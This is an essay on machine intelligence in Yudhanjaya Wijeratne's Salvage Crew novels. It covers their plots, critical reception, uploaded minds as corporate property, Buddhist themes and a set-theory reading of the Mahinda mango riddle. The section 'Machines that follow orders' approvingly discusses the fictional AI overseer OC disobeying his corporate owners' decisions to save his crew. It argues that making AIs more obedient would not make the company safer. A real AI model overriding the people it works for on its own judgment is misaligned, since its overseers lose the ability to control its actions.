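# Machine intelligence in Yudhanjaya Wijeratne's Salvage Crew series

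## The three novels and the world they share

Yudhanjaya Wijeratne is a Sri Lankan novelist, programmer and researcher. The biography on his website's *Press* page lists research on misinformation and hate speech, a Nebula Award nomination and a share of the Gratiaen Prize, a Sri Lankan literary award. He also co-founded Watchdog, a Sri Lankan fact-checking group.

Between 2020 and 2025, the Texas publisher Aethon Books published three linked space novels by Wijeratne: *The Salvage Crew*, *Pilgrim Machines* and *Choir of Hatred*. They are set in a far future whose economy depends on uploaded minds (human minds running as software), and in each novel a machine mind is in charge of a crew. In *The Salvage Crew Series*, Wijeratne uses the first book's title for the whole set, and Aethon advertises the later two as novels from the world of the Salvage Crew.

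### Governments, contractors and mercenaries

In the novels' backstory, a third world war and climate change have made it urgent for people to live beyond Earth, as the review in The Hindu explains. The United Nations takes charge of settling other stars, and large corporations follow. This makes the UN a colonial power. Nicoll (2021), in *Another Day Older*, identifies its rival as the Outer Reaches Colonial Association (ORCA) and describes the two spreading humanity across the nearer stars. They have also fought wars with each other, which are over by the time of *Choir of Hatred*.

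The companies that do the work rank below the two powers. Planetary Crusade Services, or PCS, offers to colonise a planet from start to finish. It wins the contract in the first novel because the UN wants to save money and PCS is the lowest bidder. PCS also owns that novel's narrator. Mercer Corps is a group of transhumanist mercenaries, who use technology to take themselves beyond the ordinary human body. Its members, called Mercers, compete with PCS's crew for the same wreck.

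Human space has grown to about forty light-years, according to Runalong the Shelves' *Pilgrim Machines by Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*, a blog review of the second novel. Ships still can't travel faster than light, so crews make the journeys in suspended animation. Uploaded minds can travel more easily, as signals moving at the speed of light. In *Afterword to Pilgrim Machines*, Wijeratne (2024) recalls sketching out UN and ORCA space from databases of real stars, with help from Google's interactive star map, and working out journey times with an online calculator for travel near light speed.

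The series' date is less clearly established than its geography. Nicoll places the first novel centuries from now, while Wijeratne's *Afterword to the Choir of Hatred* (2024) describes a religion in the series as existing thousands of years in the future.

### *The Salvage Crew*

Aethon Books published *The Salvage Crew* on 27 October 2020. Nathan Fillion, the lead actor of the television series *Firefly*, read the audiobook, which runs a little over eight hours.

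The story begins when a UN colony ship, the *Damn Right I Ate the Apple*, crashes on the remote planet Urmahon Beta (some reviewers spell it Urmagon). About a century later, the UN hires PCS to recover the wreck. PCS sends Amber Rose 348, or OC, a former human who now oversees salvage teams as a machine, along with the geologist Simon, the physician Anna and the engineer Milo. OC has a low opinion of all three and writes poetry in his spare time. They expect an empty planet but find large hostile animals and a Mercer ship in orbit. An injured Mercer attacks the crew, Simon kills her, and micromachines infect him. To slow the infection, OC triggers an electromagnetic pulse, which also destroys most of the crew's advanced equipment. OC asks PCS for help, but a manager replies that a rescue would be over budget and that letting the crew die would be cheaper. They finish the salvage anyway, but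 the Mercers attack their ship and delay the trip home. While they wait, food runs low, Simon kills himself and a Mercer shoots Milo. An alien intelligence called Beacon is behind some of the Mercers' behaviour. It takes over an android that OC has reactivated and uses it to talk to him. Beacon wants contact only with machines that can produce literature, and OC's poems qualify him. It moves OC's mind into the PCS ship. OC and Anna go home and make PCS's practices public, and Beacon sends them on to another world to meet intelligences more advanced than humanity.

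*The Salvage Crew* made the Audible and Washington Post bestseller lists, according to Wijeratne's page on the book. Polygon, an American games and entertainment site, named it among the best science fiction and fantasy books of 2020. Gautam Bhatia, writing in the magazine Himal Southasian, enjoyed its many references to other science fiction.

Critics disagreed about the ending. About three quarters of the novel's events belong to a survival story about a bad employer, and then an alien appears and introduces a theory of minds. Andrew Liptak, in Polygon, liked the unexpected turn into philosophy. Eric Hendel, in Strange Horizons, thought Wijeratne had changed the subject too late and that the two parts never fit together. Umang Poddar, whose Mithila Review piece came out two months before Hendel's, thought they were more closely linked, because pieces of the final idea are scattered through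 the book and a second reading connects them. OC's poetry is the obvious example, since it looks like a hobby until the reader learns that it is all Beacon cares about. SF Encyclopedia's *Wijeratne, Yudhanjaya* (2022) suggests, more tentatively, that OC and the crew may escape their troubles through some kind of transcendence.

Reviewers liked the human characters less. In *Sci-fi, spirituality, and survival*, a review for the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning, Rodrigo (2025) saw little growth in any of them and a lot of physical conflict where there could have been inner conflict. Poddar had made a similar complaint about the secondary cast, whose personalities seemed to change to suit the plot.

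### *Pilgrim Machines*

Wijeratne started a sequel in 2020, straight after the first book. He had written about fifteen thousand words when something failed between his writing software, his Chromebook and Google Drive, and the next morning only the first page remained. He lost the book again in 2024, after he had signed a contract. He no longer trusted cloud storage, so he had drafted and redrafted the whole novel on his own computer, and its drive died. He had his notes and about fifty thousand words of an older draft to rebuild from. In the afterword, Wijeratne calls the manuscript "mildly cursed" and compares it to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once its owners have replaced every plank.

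The accidents explain only part of the four-year gap. On his page about *Pilgrim Machines*, Wijeratne also mentions his work at Watchdog, which took over so much of his life after 2021 that he needed to find out whether he could still write fiction. Aethon Books published the novel on 17 September 2024, and an audiobook read by Peter Berkrot came out the same day. Wijeratne says the novel drew less attention than its predecessor but has slowly gained readers since.

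The narrator this time is a starship, the PCS *Blue Cherry Blossom*. She was once a human being who grew up around poverty, saw the stars as a way out and chose to become a machine mind. She has since worked as a cruise liner and a cargo hauler, and done some less legal jobs for the major powers, and she is bored. Then Beacon, the alien from the first novel, appears in human space as a ship, more interested in poetry than in technical specifications, and challenges humanity to build a new kind of engine and try to use it. The other ship minds choose the *Blue Cherry Blossom* for the test. The engine works, and she sets out for the centre of the galaxy with a crew that includes professional spacefarers, artists and a Buddhist priest. Even with the faster engine the trip is very long, and the crew have to give up contact with their families and with every other human ship. They see newborn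 stars in a nebula, wrecked battle fleets, an immense alien and the black hole at the galaxy's centre. They also meet another ship, the Stranger, whose ornate speech is hard to follow even in translation. Some of the crew move beyond human flesh as the years pass, and some die before the voyage is over.

The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves, who discloses receiving a free copy from the author, loved the novel, chiefly for its sense of scale and its narrator's infectious curiosity, but noted that the human crew seldom take centre stage. Most of the other available praise comes from quotations that Wijeratne chose for his own website. Readers who liked the novel disagree about its mood. Liptak calls it an optimistic journey, while an equally enthusiastic reader on Reddit's forum for printed science fiction found it melancholy and haunting. Both reactions make sense, because the characters see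 wonders but lose almost everyone they know.

### *Choir of Hatred*

The third book came much faster. Wijeratne began it almost as soon as he had finished *Pilgrim Machines*, dictated it to speech-recognition software because he had fractured his hand, and signed the afterword on 29 November 2024. Aethon Books gives the publication date as 15 April 2025. Sources conflict on whether there is an audiobook. An earlier version of the author's page (Wijeratne 2025, *Choir of Hatred*) advertises an Audible edition read by Peter Berkrot, but the publisher lists no audiobook and the newer version of the page links only to print and ebook sellers.

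The Rubber Ducks are a mercenary company that is officially a catering business. They are one of the deadliest companies still working after the wars between the UN and ORCA, but they struggle to make payroll. Their enemies can be decades away, and the fee for a contract may not cover the funerals. Their leader is an AI whose memories the others would rather not question. Something is also going wrong with reality itself, and the Ducks can't fight that with weapons.

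Wijeratne explains in his afterword that the idea began with *Dust 514*, a 2013 video game in which players fought on the ground for planets that other players were contesting from space in a companion game, *EVE Online*. In the game's fiction, soldiers moved their consciousness between a ship and a body on the surface, and Wijeratne saw that this would fit easily into a world where minds are already software. He had long pictured the space battles as naval engagements at immense range, with the enemy out of sight, and rereading Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels helped him think through the consequences. For the parts about police and secret police, he borrowed the cold tone of the SCP wiki, a collaborative fiction site whose stories are written as an agency's files on dangerous anomalies. He also mentions that the mood of *Shutter Island* crept in. That thriller, about an investigator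 who can't rely on his own mind, suits a story with a leader whose memories nobody wants to examine.

On his page for *Choir of Hatred*, Wijeratne warns that it is a "Marmite book", one that people tend to love or hate, and that readers who enjoyed the first two novels won't necessarily enjoy this one. Critics seem to have paid it little attention. The reader site Margins gives it an average rating of 4.35, but without the number of votes, we can't tell whether that reflects a wide audience or a few fans.

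### Separate stories, and the debt to Banks

Rodrigo reasonably calls the three books a trilogy, though they don't tell one continuous story. Wijeratne insists that each book stands alone and that events in one only have knock-on effects in the others. The plots support this. OC's first contact with Beacon makes the *Blue Cherry Blossom*'s voyage possible, but the voyage has its own narrator and crew, and Runalong the Shelves thought newcomers could start with that book. *Choir of Hatred* connects to the first novel mainly by explaining how a piece of hardware, the *Hestia Alpha* ship-body, came to be where it is in OC's story. There is also no sign that Wijeratne planned three books and then stopped. Zeno Agency's *London 2026 Catalogue* (2026), his agents' list of titles for sale, includes no fourth Salvage Crew novel, but it does include his new comic fantasy about a conman in the shape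 of a cat.

The model for this loose arrangement is the Culture, Iain M. Banks's series about a post-scarcity society guided by benevolent machine minds. Banks also set largely separate stories in one universe and let the events of some affect others. Wijeratne rereads the series regularly and credits one of its novels, *Excession*, with pushing him to finish *Pilgrim Machines*. In *Excession*, the machine minds of great starships confront an alien object far beyond their understanding. The *Blue Cherry Blossom* is in roughly the same position with Beacon.

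Politically, though, Wijeratne describes his world as "almost an antithesis" of Banks's gently anarchist Culture. People in the Culture don't need to earn a living, whereas nearly everyone in the Salvage Crew books, including the machines, works under contract. An employer can conclude that the deaths of three stranded workers would be good for the budget.

Wijeratne doesn't seem to have started out with this contrast in mind. His page for *The Salvage Crew* lists colony-building games, Peter Watts's *Blindsight* and Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* among its inspirations, but not Banks. By his own account, repeatedly rewriting *Pilgrim Machines* made clear to him what sort of mirror he wanted to hold up, and he noticed only during *Choir of Hatred* that he was building a series the way Banks had. The description fits *The Salvage Crew* closely and *Choir of Hatred*, with its killing for money,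 perhaps more closely. It fits *Pilgrim Machines* less well, because although the same companies and scheming are in the background, the ship leaves most of that behind to explore the galaxy, as a Culture ship might well have done.

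## Uploaded minds and the companies that own them

OC and the *Blue Cherry Blossom* are both uploaded minds. Each was a person before becoming a machine, and now runs as software with that person's memories and temperament. An AI built from scratch has no earlier life to draw on, so its makers have to supply any wants and habits it has, by writing rules or by training a program on data. Either kind could fly a ship or run a salvage team, so you can't tell them apart by the work they do.

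OC spent many years on space missions for corporations before deciding to try for immortality, according to Runalong the Shelves' *The Salvage Crew by Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*, a review of the first novel. PCS made uploading sound gentle. Religion News Service's *In 'The Salvage Crew,' a Buddhist AI poet seeks aliens and enlightenment* quotes OC's memory of company officials pointing out that he was a Nyogi Buddhist, a follower of the series' invented religion, and telling him to think of it as rebirth. The ship *Blue Cherry Blossom* made the same choice to escape poverty. Someone has to stay awake while the crew sleeps between stars, and Runalong the Shelves explains that ships with minds like hers are the main reason people have spread as far as they have.

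The first novel also has a manufactured machine to compare with the uploaded minds, an android named Shen that OC reactivates. Eric Hendel, in Strange Horizons, quotes a scene in which Beacon asks Shen his purpose. Shen replies that it is to serve, and when Beacon asks what he serves, he has a default answer ready about administrator protocols and user privileges. OC, by contrast, spends his first pages complaining about the crew PCS has given him. But it isn't clear that Shen lacks an inner life. Wijeratne tells that scene from Shen's point of view, and the reviewer in The Hindu quotes an android's mechanically worded but real thought that storytelling means arranging facts into a sequence that will please the recipient.

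Wijeratne had a narrative reason for making OC a former human. In Runalong the Shelves' *Interviewing Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*, he traces OC partly to Cortana, the AI companion in the *Halo* video games, whose makers created her by imprinting a human mind. He says many people imagine an AI as a digitised human, without the real strangeness of the aliens in Peter Watts's *Blindsight*. He liked that *Halo* gave an in-story reason for Cortana to be quirky, emotional and easy to get attached to, and OC's human origin serves the same purpose.

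### Is OC an AI?

People who write about OC disagree on what to call him. Aethon's blurb for Wijeratne's *The Salvage Crew* calls him "an AI overseer", and Wijeratne calls him "a less-than-Zen AI" in *Foreword to The Salvage Crew*. The reviewer in The Hindu prefers "a kind of hybrid AI", once human and now digitised. SF Encyclopedia describes him as a "Brain in a Box" who seems close to earning full AI status.

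"Brain in a box" is misleading if taken literally, because OC has no living tissue and Beacon can move his mind into a ship. The remark about full AI status is more useful, because it suggests that "AI" is a rank in this world. A Goodreads reviewer understood it the same way, describing OC as still trying to prove himself centuries after his upload, in the hope of moving up. If so, most of the disagreement goes away, because OC is an uploaded human who works as an AI.

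OC's feelings tell us little about whether a manufactured mind could have any, because OC was a man who could already feel fear, and the upload didn't take it away. Rodrigo found this capacity for fear gripping and thought it challenged the usual stories about unfeeling, purely logical robots, but it would do so only if someone had built OC from scratch.

The choice also changes what his loyalty to the crew means. Because OC used to be human, his refusal to abandon three humans can be read as standing by his own kind, where a built machine would be showing kindness to another sort of creature. That reading becomes less comfortable as the book casts doubt on how human he still is. The book blogger Mike Finn noticed that OC thinks of himself as an ex-person but is much less human in his reactions than he believes. The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves saw OC beginning to realise that he now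 regards humans as something other than what he is. Their irrational quarrels surprise him, and he has one of the crew test food made from an alien animal.

### Whether the person survives the move

Two familiar views differ on what makes someone the same person over time. On one, a person survives only if their body does, so the man who accepted PCS's offer is dead and OC is a machine that remembers being him. On the other, a person survives if their memories, character and concerns carry on.

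*The Salvage Crew* mostly assumes the second view. Religion News Service reports that the other AIs scold OC for hanging on to human worries and craving company, a criticism that would have little point if he were a program with no human past. Hendel's review in Strange Horizons notes that "Amber Rose 348" seems to be the designation of the hardware rather than a name. Yet after Beacon moves him out of that hardware, he is still OC and still grieves for his crew. Black Orchid, a fellow AI at PCS, makes the same assumption when it tells OC that minds like theirs exist beyond "these metal cages" and that he can escape as long as his ship stays in orbit.

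Memory is an imperfect guide to identity, though. According to the same Goodreads reader, OC sometimes wakes from maintenance to find poems he doesn't remember writing. If being the same person required remembering everything one had done, someone else would have written them. That standard seems too strict, since people forget things they did last week without becoming someone new.

A Goodreads reviewer of Wijeratne's *Pilgrim Machines* wondered whether these machines might only think they were once human, but decided that their longing for adventure and immortality made a human past more likely. This is weak evidence, because a program with invented memories could have the same longings and would have no way to tell from the inside whether it had ever been human.

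The same novel raises the problem directly through the Ship of Theseus and its replaced planks. Liptak's *Sailing off the edge of the map* recounts how one of the superintelligences that the *Blue Cherry Blossom* meets laughs at the puzzle. It explains that the puzzle leaves out time. Everything is always changing, even when all its parts stay the same, so a ship with its original planks is also different from the ship that left port.

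This is a good answer to the puzzle about planks. If nobody stays exactly the same from one year to the next, survival can't require it, and becoming a starship might be one more change in a long life, though a drastic one. The answer is weaker for uploads. Minds in this world travel between stars as signals, and sending a signal, unlike sailing a wooden ship, doesn't by itself remove the original. A "transfer" of a mind looks like a journey only because the original stops. If it kept running, two minds would remember the same childhood, both having changed over time in the ordinary way, and the superintelligence's remark gives no reason to pick one over the other.

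*Choir of Hatred* puts this kind of transfer to military use. In describing what he borrowed from *Dust 514*, Wijeratne speaks of transferring a consciousness between ship and soldier, not copying it. He also calls the *Hestia Alpha*, the hardware whose history the book explains, a "ship-body", which suggests that a ship is just another body for a mind to occupy. The Rubber Ducks still lose people and have to pay for funerals, so death clearly still matters to people who can do this. They also can't rely on memory to establish who everyone is, because they would rather leave their own leader's memories alone.

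Aethon Books advertises the novel as a tale of "the fine line between killing others – and killing yourself". Neither the publisher nor Wijeratne explains the phrase. Because minds move between bodies, it could be literal, and a soldier might fire on another version of himself. The debt to *Dust 514* makes this reading possible but doesn't confirm it. The phrase could also mean only that killing for a living destroys the killer, which would suit a book that Wijeratne describes as being about hatred and about "killing, mostly for money".

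### What PCS owns

OC consented to his upload and is now company property, two facts that are hard to reconcile. PCS's position requires him to be both the same person who consented, since otherwise it has no agreement with him, and a thing, since otherwise it can't own him. None of the reviewers describes the problem in quite this way.

The bargain gave OC, who wanted immortality, centuries of extra life, and it got the *Blue Cherry Blossom* out of poverty and into space. But she chose it when her alternative was poverty, in a future where "living isn't for the poor," as a machine says in a line The Hindu quotes from the first novel. Even a free choice might not be enough to justify the bargain. Most legal systems today don't let people sell themselves outright, even willingly, partly because the seller can't change his mind afterwards.

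An uploaded worker also depends on its employer in a way that no human employee does, because PCS controls the machine that OC runs on. One Goodreads reader of the novel took the terms of the mission to be that OC must bring home the salvage to get an upgrade and continue to exist.

A company can also own a mind that isn't software. Simon, the geologist, grew up in a simulation. In a passage that Hendel quotes in Strange Horizons, OC explains that a corporation bought Simon as a child, put a needle into his brainstem and broadcast his experiences as reality television. Gangs beat him up in the simulation while a real audience watched. OC is furious about it. The corporation sold Simon's suffering as entertainment and had no use for his labour in the normal sense.

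Hendel sees this as part of a theme that runs through most of the book, the danger of commodifying human life. The clearest example comes when OC asks for more supplies and Black Orchid replies that his crew are some of the worst on file and that "some things would be better off payroll than on". The "things" are Simon, Anna and Milo. Black Orchid then invites OC to see himself as a different class of employee, one who, unlike the crew, can leave the planet without his body. OC refuses and vows to keep his people alive.

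Hendel goes further and concludes that a corrupt AI behind PCS sent the crew to Urmahon Beta to kill them, which would explain why they are so badly suited to the job. The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves gives a more mundane explanation, that they were expendable people who were available at short notice. It is hard to say whether deliberately sending people to their deaths is worse than using expendable people to fill vacancies.

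Umang Poddar, in the Mithila Review, was more interested in the working conditions. One of them is that PCS provides insurance cover only if the crew recover at least 70 per cent of the salvage target. The crew are therefore least likely to be covered when something goes badly wrong. After OC's electromagnetic pulse, for example, they have to reach the same target with much worse tools. The reviewer in The Hindu describes a harsher penalty, in which a team that misses its target value stays on the planet.

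Poddar compared this to firms such as Amazon, where people have to keep pace with computers and are miserable as a result. In this reading, OC is part of the problem, a machine that pressures the workers and monitors everything they do when they sometimes need a celebration. Hendel sees OC as their protector. Both descriptions are fair because OC is a middle manager, and the job Poddar objects to makes him a more interesting character. He watches the crew on behalf of a company that is also judging him, and Finn describes the pressure on him to do what an overseer should, cut his losses and leave them behind.

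Poddar complains that the secondary characters' personalities bend to fit the plot. This flaw somewhat weakens the novel's criticism of a company that treats workers as interchangeable parts, because the workers themselves should seem distinct. It is partly excusable because most of the story is narrated by a boss who, as Finn puts it, sizes up his crew like components of doubtful manufacture. It also has a practical cause. Wijeratne told Runalong the Shelves that he had a program generate the statistics for all three crew members. Simon's childhood is horrible enough to make the point about ownership without much help from his personality, but Anna and Milo have less in their backgrounds to convey it.

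### Machines that follow orders

Religion News Service reports that Wijeratne had seen too many stories about evil robots and rogue AIs trying to take over the world, and wanted to write about humans and AIs working together in deep space. At first sight, he didn't entirely succeed. Black Orchid is an AI that would let three people die. A Goodreads reviewer of Wijeratne's *Pilgrim Machines* describes PCS itself as AI-controlled, so in a sense machines have already taken over at least this one company.

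Black Orchid refuses the supplies for the reason that a human accountant might give. It has no quarrel with humanity and no secret plan. The AI that disobeys is OC, and he does it to save people. A good deal of the danger in *The Salvage Crew* comes from a machine that does exactly what its owners want, rather than from one that stops obeying them, as in the usual story. It would therefore be hard to make PCS safer by making its AIs more obedient. Beacon, which does the crew far more harm than Black Orchid does, is a separate case, because it is an alien machine that doesn't work for anyone in human space.

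None of this amounts to a plan for reform. OC and Anna expose PCS when they get home, but the company is still sending out ships in *Pilgrim Machines*, and the *Blue Cherry Blossom* escapes the company's business mainly by travelling very far away. Liptak describes how the ship's former commercial and political concerns become irrelevant as she travels, until the amount of capital anyone has accumulated hardly seems to matter. This is a happy outcome for one ship and her crew, but it doesn't help the uploads still hauling cargo at home.

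*Choir of Hatred*, the third novel, returns to the people who can't leave. In the first novel, another machine mind tells OC that "everything in the universe is a function of budget and power", a line quoted in The Hindu. Aethon Books describes the third novel's universe in similar terms, as one where everything is a function of "power and profit". An AI runs the Rubber Ducks, and they have as much trouble making payroll as anyone else.

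## Buddhism and machine minds

When PCS officials told OC to think of his upload as rebirth, they were using his religion to sell him a contract. Buddhists generally see rebirth as something to escape, though the comparison sounds comforting to anyone who pictures it as another chance at life. In Buddhist teaching, beings are reborn again and again, as gods, humans, animals or worse, and their deliberate actions, or karma, shape what they become. They suffer in all these lives because they crave things that don't last. Enlightenment means seeing the world clearly enough to stop craving, and whoever reaches it isn't reborn.

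OC accepted PCS's offer because he wanted to live forever, a desire his religion advises people to give up. The Buddha counted the craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering. Becoming a machine hasn't brought OC much peace. Religion News Service reports that he still worries about having too much to do and too little time and money, as he did when he was a man. He complains that you can't choose your next life even when you are software.

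The doctrine of non-self limits what the comparison with rebirth can show. Buddhists deny that a person has a permanent soul. They see a person as a stream of physical and mental events, each helping to cause the next, and rebirth continues the stream without passing on anything fixed. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, explains why someone reborn is still responsible for what the earlier person did. A thief takes mangoes from a tree and argues that they aren't the ones the owner planted. He is still guilty, because the mangoes he took grew from the planted ones. OC's mind grew out of a man's mind in a similar way, so a Buddhist could say that he inherits the consequences of the man's bargain without being exactly the same person. That view would partly help PCS, but inheriting the consequences of a choice doesn't make anyone company property.

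### Do you have to be a Buddhist?

MarilynW, a Goodreads reviewer of Wijeratne's *The Salvage Crew*, wrote that being a Buddhist "seems to be one of the requirements" for rebirth as a machine mind, but admitted not really knowing how it works.

The officials remind OC that he is a Nyogi Buddhist and invite him to think of uploading as rebirth. A recruiter would say this to put a Buddhist at ease whether or not the company also uploaded Christians and atheists, so the remark doesn't establish a religious requirement. A reader on NetGalley, a site where publishers offer advance copies, describes the upload as a career step for OC, who joined PCS as a human, became a super-soldier and then agreed to be digitised. The *Blue Cherry Blossom* is better evidence against a requirement, because Runalong the Shelves explains why she became a machine without mentioning a religious condition. PCS may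 still have had a rule about religion, but it seems more likely that it adapted its pitch to the person it was recruiting.

If MarilynW did misread the scene, the mistake supports a complaint in The Morning. Rodrigo, who reviewed *The Salvage Crew* for the paper in 2025, found the Buddhist philosophy a fresh twist in a genre that rarely uses it. But Rodrigo thought Wijeratne explained so little of it that readers of other faiths would struggle with the finer points of rebirth and belief. MarilynW, who isn't Buddhist, wondered the same thing. A reader who doesn't know that Buddhists hope to escape rebirth will miss how bad the company's offer is. Allison Hurd, another Goodreads reviewer, disliked much of the novel but enjoyed its Buddhism, particularly where it came up against immortality.

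### Nyogi Buddhism and its author

Wijeratne's notes on the books don't give Nyogi Buddhism a creed of its own, and it mostly applies old ideas to new situations. When a crew member falls deathly ill, OC wonders what they did in a past life to bring it on. In a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, Black Orchid refuses him supplies and he says it can be reborn as a colony of intestinal bacteria. The insult implies that a machine mind is still in the cycle of rebirth and could come back as something alive.

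In his afterword to *Pilgrim Machines*, Wijeratne calls himself a Buddhist from a mostly Theravada Buddhist country. He told Religion News Service that he had left behind "the militant Buddhism of my childhood" for a more personal interpretation of the Buddha's teaching, with little organised religion or ritual. He also said that he was certainly not enlightened and was learning to live with a few desires. He is more sceptical about religion in general in his foreword to the first novel, where he suggests that people's habit of finding patterns in random events might explain, "if you stretch the idea a bit," how a lot of religions began. OC may be showing the same habit when he looks for the cause of an illness in a past life.

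Religion News Service describes OC, like his author, as a spiritual work in progress. The other AIs criticize him for craving human company, and they seem to have a good Buddhist case, since the four noble truths trace suffering to craving. Yet Black Orchid, which has no such attachment to OC's crew, would let three people die. Buddhists value compassion as well as detachment. Caring whether someone lives is different from needing their company, and OC struggles because he does both. Wijeratne sums up the teaching in practical terms, saying that we can't change what happens to us but can change how we respond.

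OC is an unusual Buddhist for science fiction because he frets, swears about his employer and gets fond of people. James McGrath, a professor of religion, told Religion News Service that the genre often uses Buddhism as its model of a good religion. His examples were the Vulcans of *Star Trek* and the Jedi of *Star Wars*, who play down emotion and material attachments.

In *Afterword to Choir of Hatred*, Wijeratne blames "the current sorry state of laws in Sri Lanka" for obliging him to say that Nyogi Buddhism is fictional and entirely his own creation. He doesn't name the laws. He adds that nobody should infer ill intent towards any religion now operating in the country, and that Nyogi Buddhism takes inspiration from the present-day canon without claiming to be its successor. Because he says he was obliged to make this disclaimer, it is poor evidence of how far the fictional religion has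 moved from the real one. He also identifies two passages of the novel that come fairly directly from Sri Lankan Buddhism, both of which belong to a character called Workshop.

### Workshop's problem

In *Choir of Hatred*, Workshop sets the protagonist a puzzle about space stations. Wijeratne adapted the puzzle from a story that Sri Lankan Buddhists still teach about how their religion reached the island. The story appears in *The Mahavamsa*, which Wilhelm Geiger translated into English in 1912. The monk Mahanama composed this chronicle in the late fifth or early sixth century, and later monks continued it.

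The chronicle's fourteenth chapter, *The Entry into the Capital*, opens with King Devanampiya Tissa hunting with forty thousand men. Wijeratne dates this to 248 BC, more than seven hundred years before Mahanama wrote. A mountain god takes the form of a stag and leads the king to Mahinda, a monk and the son of the Indian emperor Asoka. Mahinda has come through the air to spread Buddhism. The sight of him terrifies the king, who takes him for a spirit when Mahinda calls out "Tissa". The king's fear passes once Mahinda explains who he is. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Entry into the City*, a translation of a related version, notes that the name of the meeting place means Mango Plain and perhaps comes from the conversation that followed.

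Mahinda asks what kind of tree is in front of them, and the king says it is a mango. The king agrees that there are many other mangoes and many trees that aren't mangoes. Mahinda then asks whether there are any trees besides the other mangoes and the trees that aren't mangoes. The king answers that there is this mango tree, and Mahinda praises his shrewd wit.

To restate this as a set problem, let T be the set of all trees, M the set of all mango trees and m the tree in front of the king. The other mangoes are M without m, written M \ {m}, and the trees that aren't mangoes are T \ M. Mahinda wants to know what remains of T after you remove both groups:

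T \ [(M \ {m}) ∪ (T \ M)] = {m}

Removing T \ M leaves only the mangoes. Removing M \ {m} from those leaves one tree, the mango they are looking at.

The question is tricky because mangoes and non-mangoes together make up all trees. Anyone who misses the word "other" will work out T \ [M ∪ (T \ M)] instead, which is the empty set, and reply that no trees remain. The king has to notice that Mahinda excluded one mango from the first group.

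Mahinda then tries the same thing with people. The king has many relatives, and even more people aren't related to him. Mahinda asks whether there is anyone besides the relatives and the others, and the king replies, "There is yet myself, sir." The logic is less tidy than it was with the trees, because if the king isn't his own relative, then strictly speaking he is one of the people who aren't his relatives, and nobody remains. His answer works only if "the others" means people other than him. But this time the king has to remember that he is one of the people he is sorting, which he didn't have to do with the trees. "Myself" is a slightly funny answer to give a monk whose religion denies a permanent self, though Buddhists don't object to the everyday use of the word.

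Wijeratne says it took him a few years after *The Salvage Crew* to realise that the old story was a set theory problem, and he calls it "a pretty decent test of intelligence". He doesn't argue the point at length, but his retelling suggests why. Mahinda wants to know whether the king can think clearly before teaching him a philosophy. The problem requires little education, since you only need to know what a mango is. Workshop can use space stations instead because the reasoning doesn't depend on the objects being mangoes.

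Someone who passes can keep several groups in mind at once and understand an odd question exactly as the speaker put it. For a machine, understanding the question is harder than answering it, because once somebody has written it in symbols, a few lines of code can subtract one list from another. A correct answer might also come from memory, which is a real risk because people still teach the story. The second round helps a little, because someone who had memorised only the reply about the mango tree would get stuck on the relatives. Neither round can show whether the one answering has feelings or would treat anyone well.

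After the test, Mahinda preaches the lesser discourse on the simile of the elephant's footprint, in which the Buddha describes a tracker who finds a large footprint in the forest. A good tracker doesn't conclude that a big bull elephant made it, because some small females have large feet. He follows the trail until he sees the animal. Similarly, a right answer about mangoes is weak evidence that justifies looking further.

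Not much depends on the king's answer, either, since his forty thousand men convert with him at the end of the sermon without having to solve anything. Failing Beacon's test for poetry in the first novel has much worse consequences. Hendel points out in Strange Horizons that Beacon torments the crew because it doesn't recognise them as intelligent.

### Workshop's verse

Workshop also shares a verse with a very different attitude to other minds. It is Wijeratne's translation of the Karaniya Metta Sutta, a short text from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. He tried to keep the translation faithful but deliberately added a little linguistic drift, which suits a text that has supposedly been in use for thousands more years.

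*Metta* is the Pali word for loving-kindness, or goodwill. In the sutta, the Buddha teaches his followers to wish happiness to all living beings, weak or strong, seen or unseen, near or far, already born or still to be born. He compares this attitude to that of a mother who would protect her only child with her life. The pairs divide up all beings much as Mahinda divides up the trees, but they are meant to include everyone, and no one has to solve a riddle or write a poem to deserve goodwill. The teaching covers uploaded minds only if they count as living beings. OC's remark about intestinal bacteria suggests that he, at least, thinks they do.

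The verse is an odd inclusion in this novel. In an earlier copy of the afterword, Wijeratne describes the first book as "the nervous wreck making first contact" and the second as a long, slow slippage into the void. The third, his book about hatred, is also about being "unsure, unable, unkind, and unhinged". The Rubber Ducks kill people for money, and the sutta rejects that trade outright.

### The starving Buddha and the voyage

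In *Pilgrim Machines*, Wijeratne borrows from the story of the Buddha's life. A temple near where Wijeratne used to live once had a statue of the Buddha as "a terrible, savaged skeleton". It showed Siddhartha Gautama before his enlightenment, when he supposedly starved himself and meditated with rotting corpses to understand death. In the afterword, Wijeratne traces the Graveyard Keeper to that image and describes another character, Ember, as "a Buddha in analogue, Gautama freed from illusion".

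In the traditional story, the starvation doesn't work. Gautama comes close to death, decides that punishing his body teaches him nothing, accepts some food and reaches enlightenment soon afterwards. The Graveyard Keeper and Ember seem to correspond to the same man before and after his enlightenment, though Wijeratne doesn't say so explicitly. The failure of starvation is also relevant to the novel because people in it give up their flesh altogether. OC has had no body of flesh for centuries but is still anxious and wants company.

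Liptak reads the whole voyage as "a journey about enlightenment". He thinks people sometimes make such journeys out of faith that there are things larger than they can comprehend, and that they have to leave part of themselves behind to understand. He also places the novel in a long line of science fiction about transcendence and superintelligence that includes work by Olaf Stapledon and Arthur C. Clarke. The reviewer at Runalong the Shelves notices Buddhist philosophy in the book's treatment of travel, where people set out partly because they know the journey will change them.

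This reading suits the crew, who give up their families for the voyage, much as Gautama left his wife and son to look for the truth. It suits the ship less well, because the *Blue Cherry Blossom* sets out from boredom and curiosity, and what she finds makes her want to see more. A Buddhist would expect enlightenment to quiet that kind of wanting. For Liptak, enlightenment mainly means learning how large the universe is and how little our affairs count in it. The Buddha's version also requires giving up the belief in a fixed self, and the ship hears a similar idea from the superintelligence that laughs at the Ship of Theseus.

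## Alien minds, language and machine-written text

Some machine minds in these novels neither began as people nor were built by humans. Beacon is the first of these that anyone in human space meets. Eric Hendel, in Strange Horizons, describes it as a planet-spanning AI that an alien civilisation created to search for intelligent life. In the second novel, *Pilgrim Machines*, it appears as a ship, and a Goodreads reviewer calls it an immense probe. These descriptions are compatible if Beacon, like the uploaded minds, can occupy more than one body.

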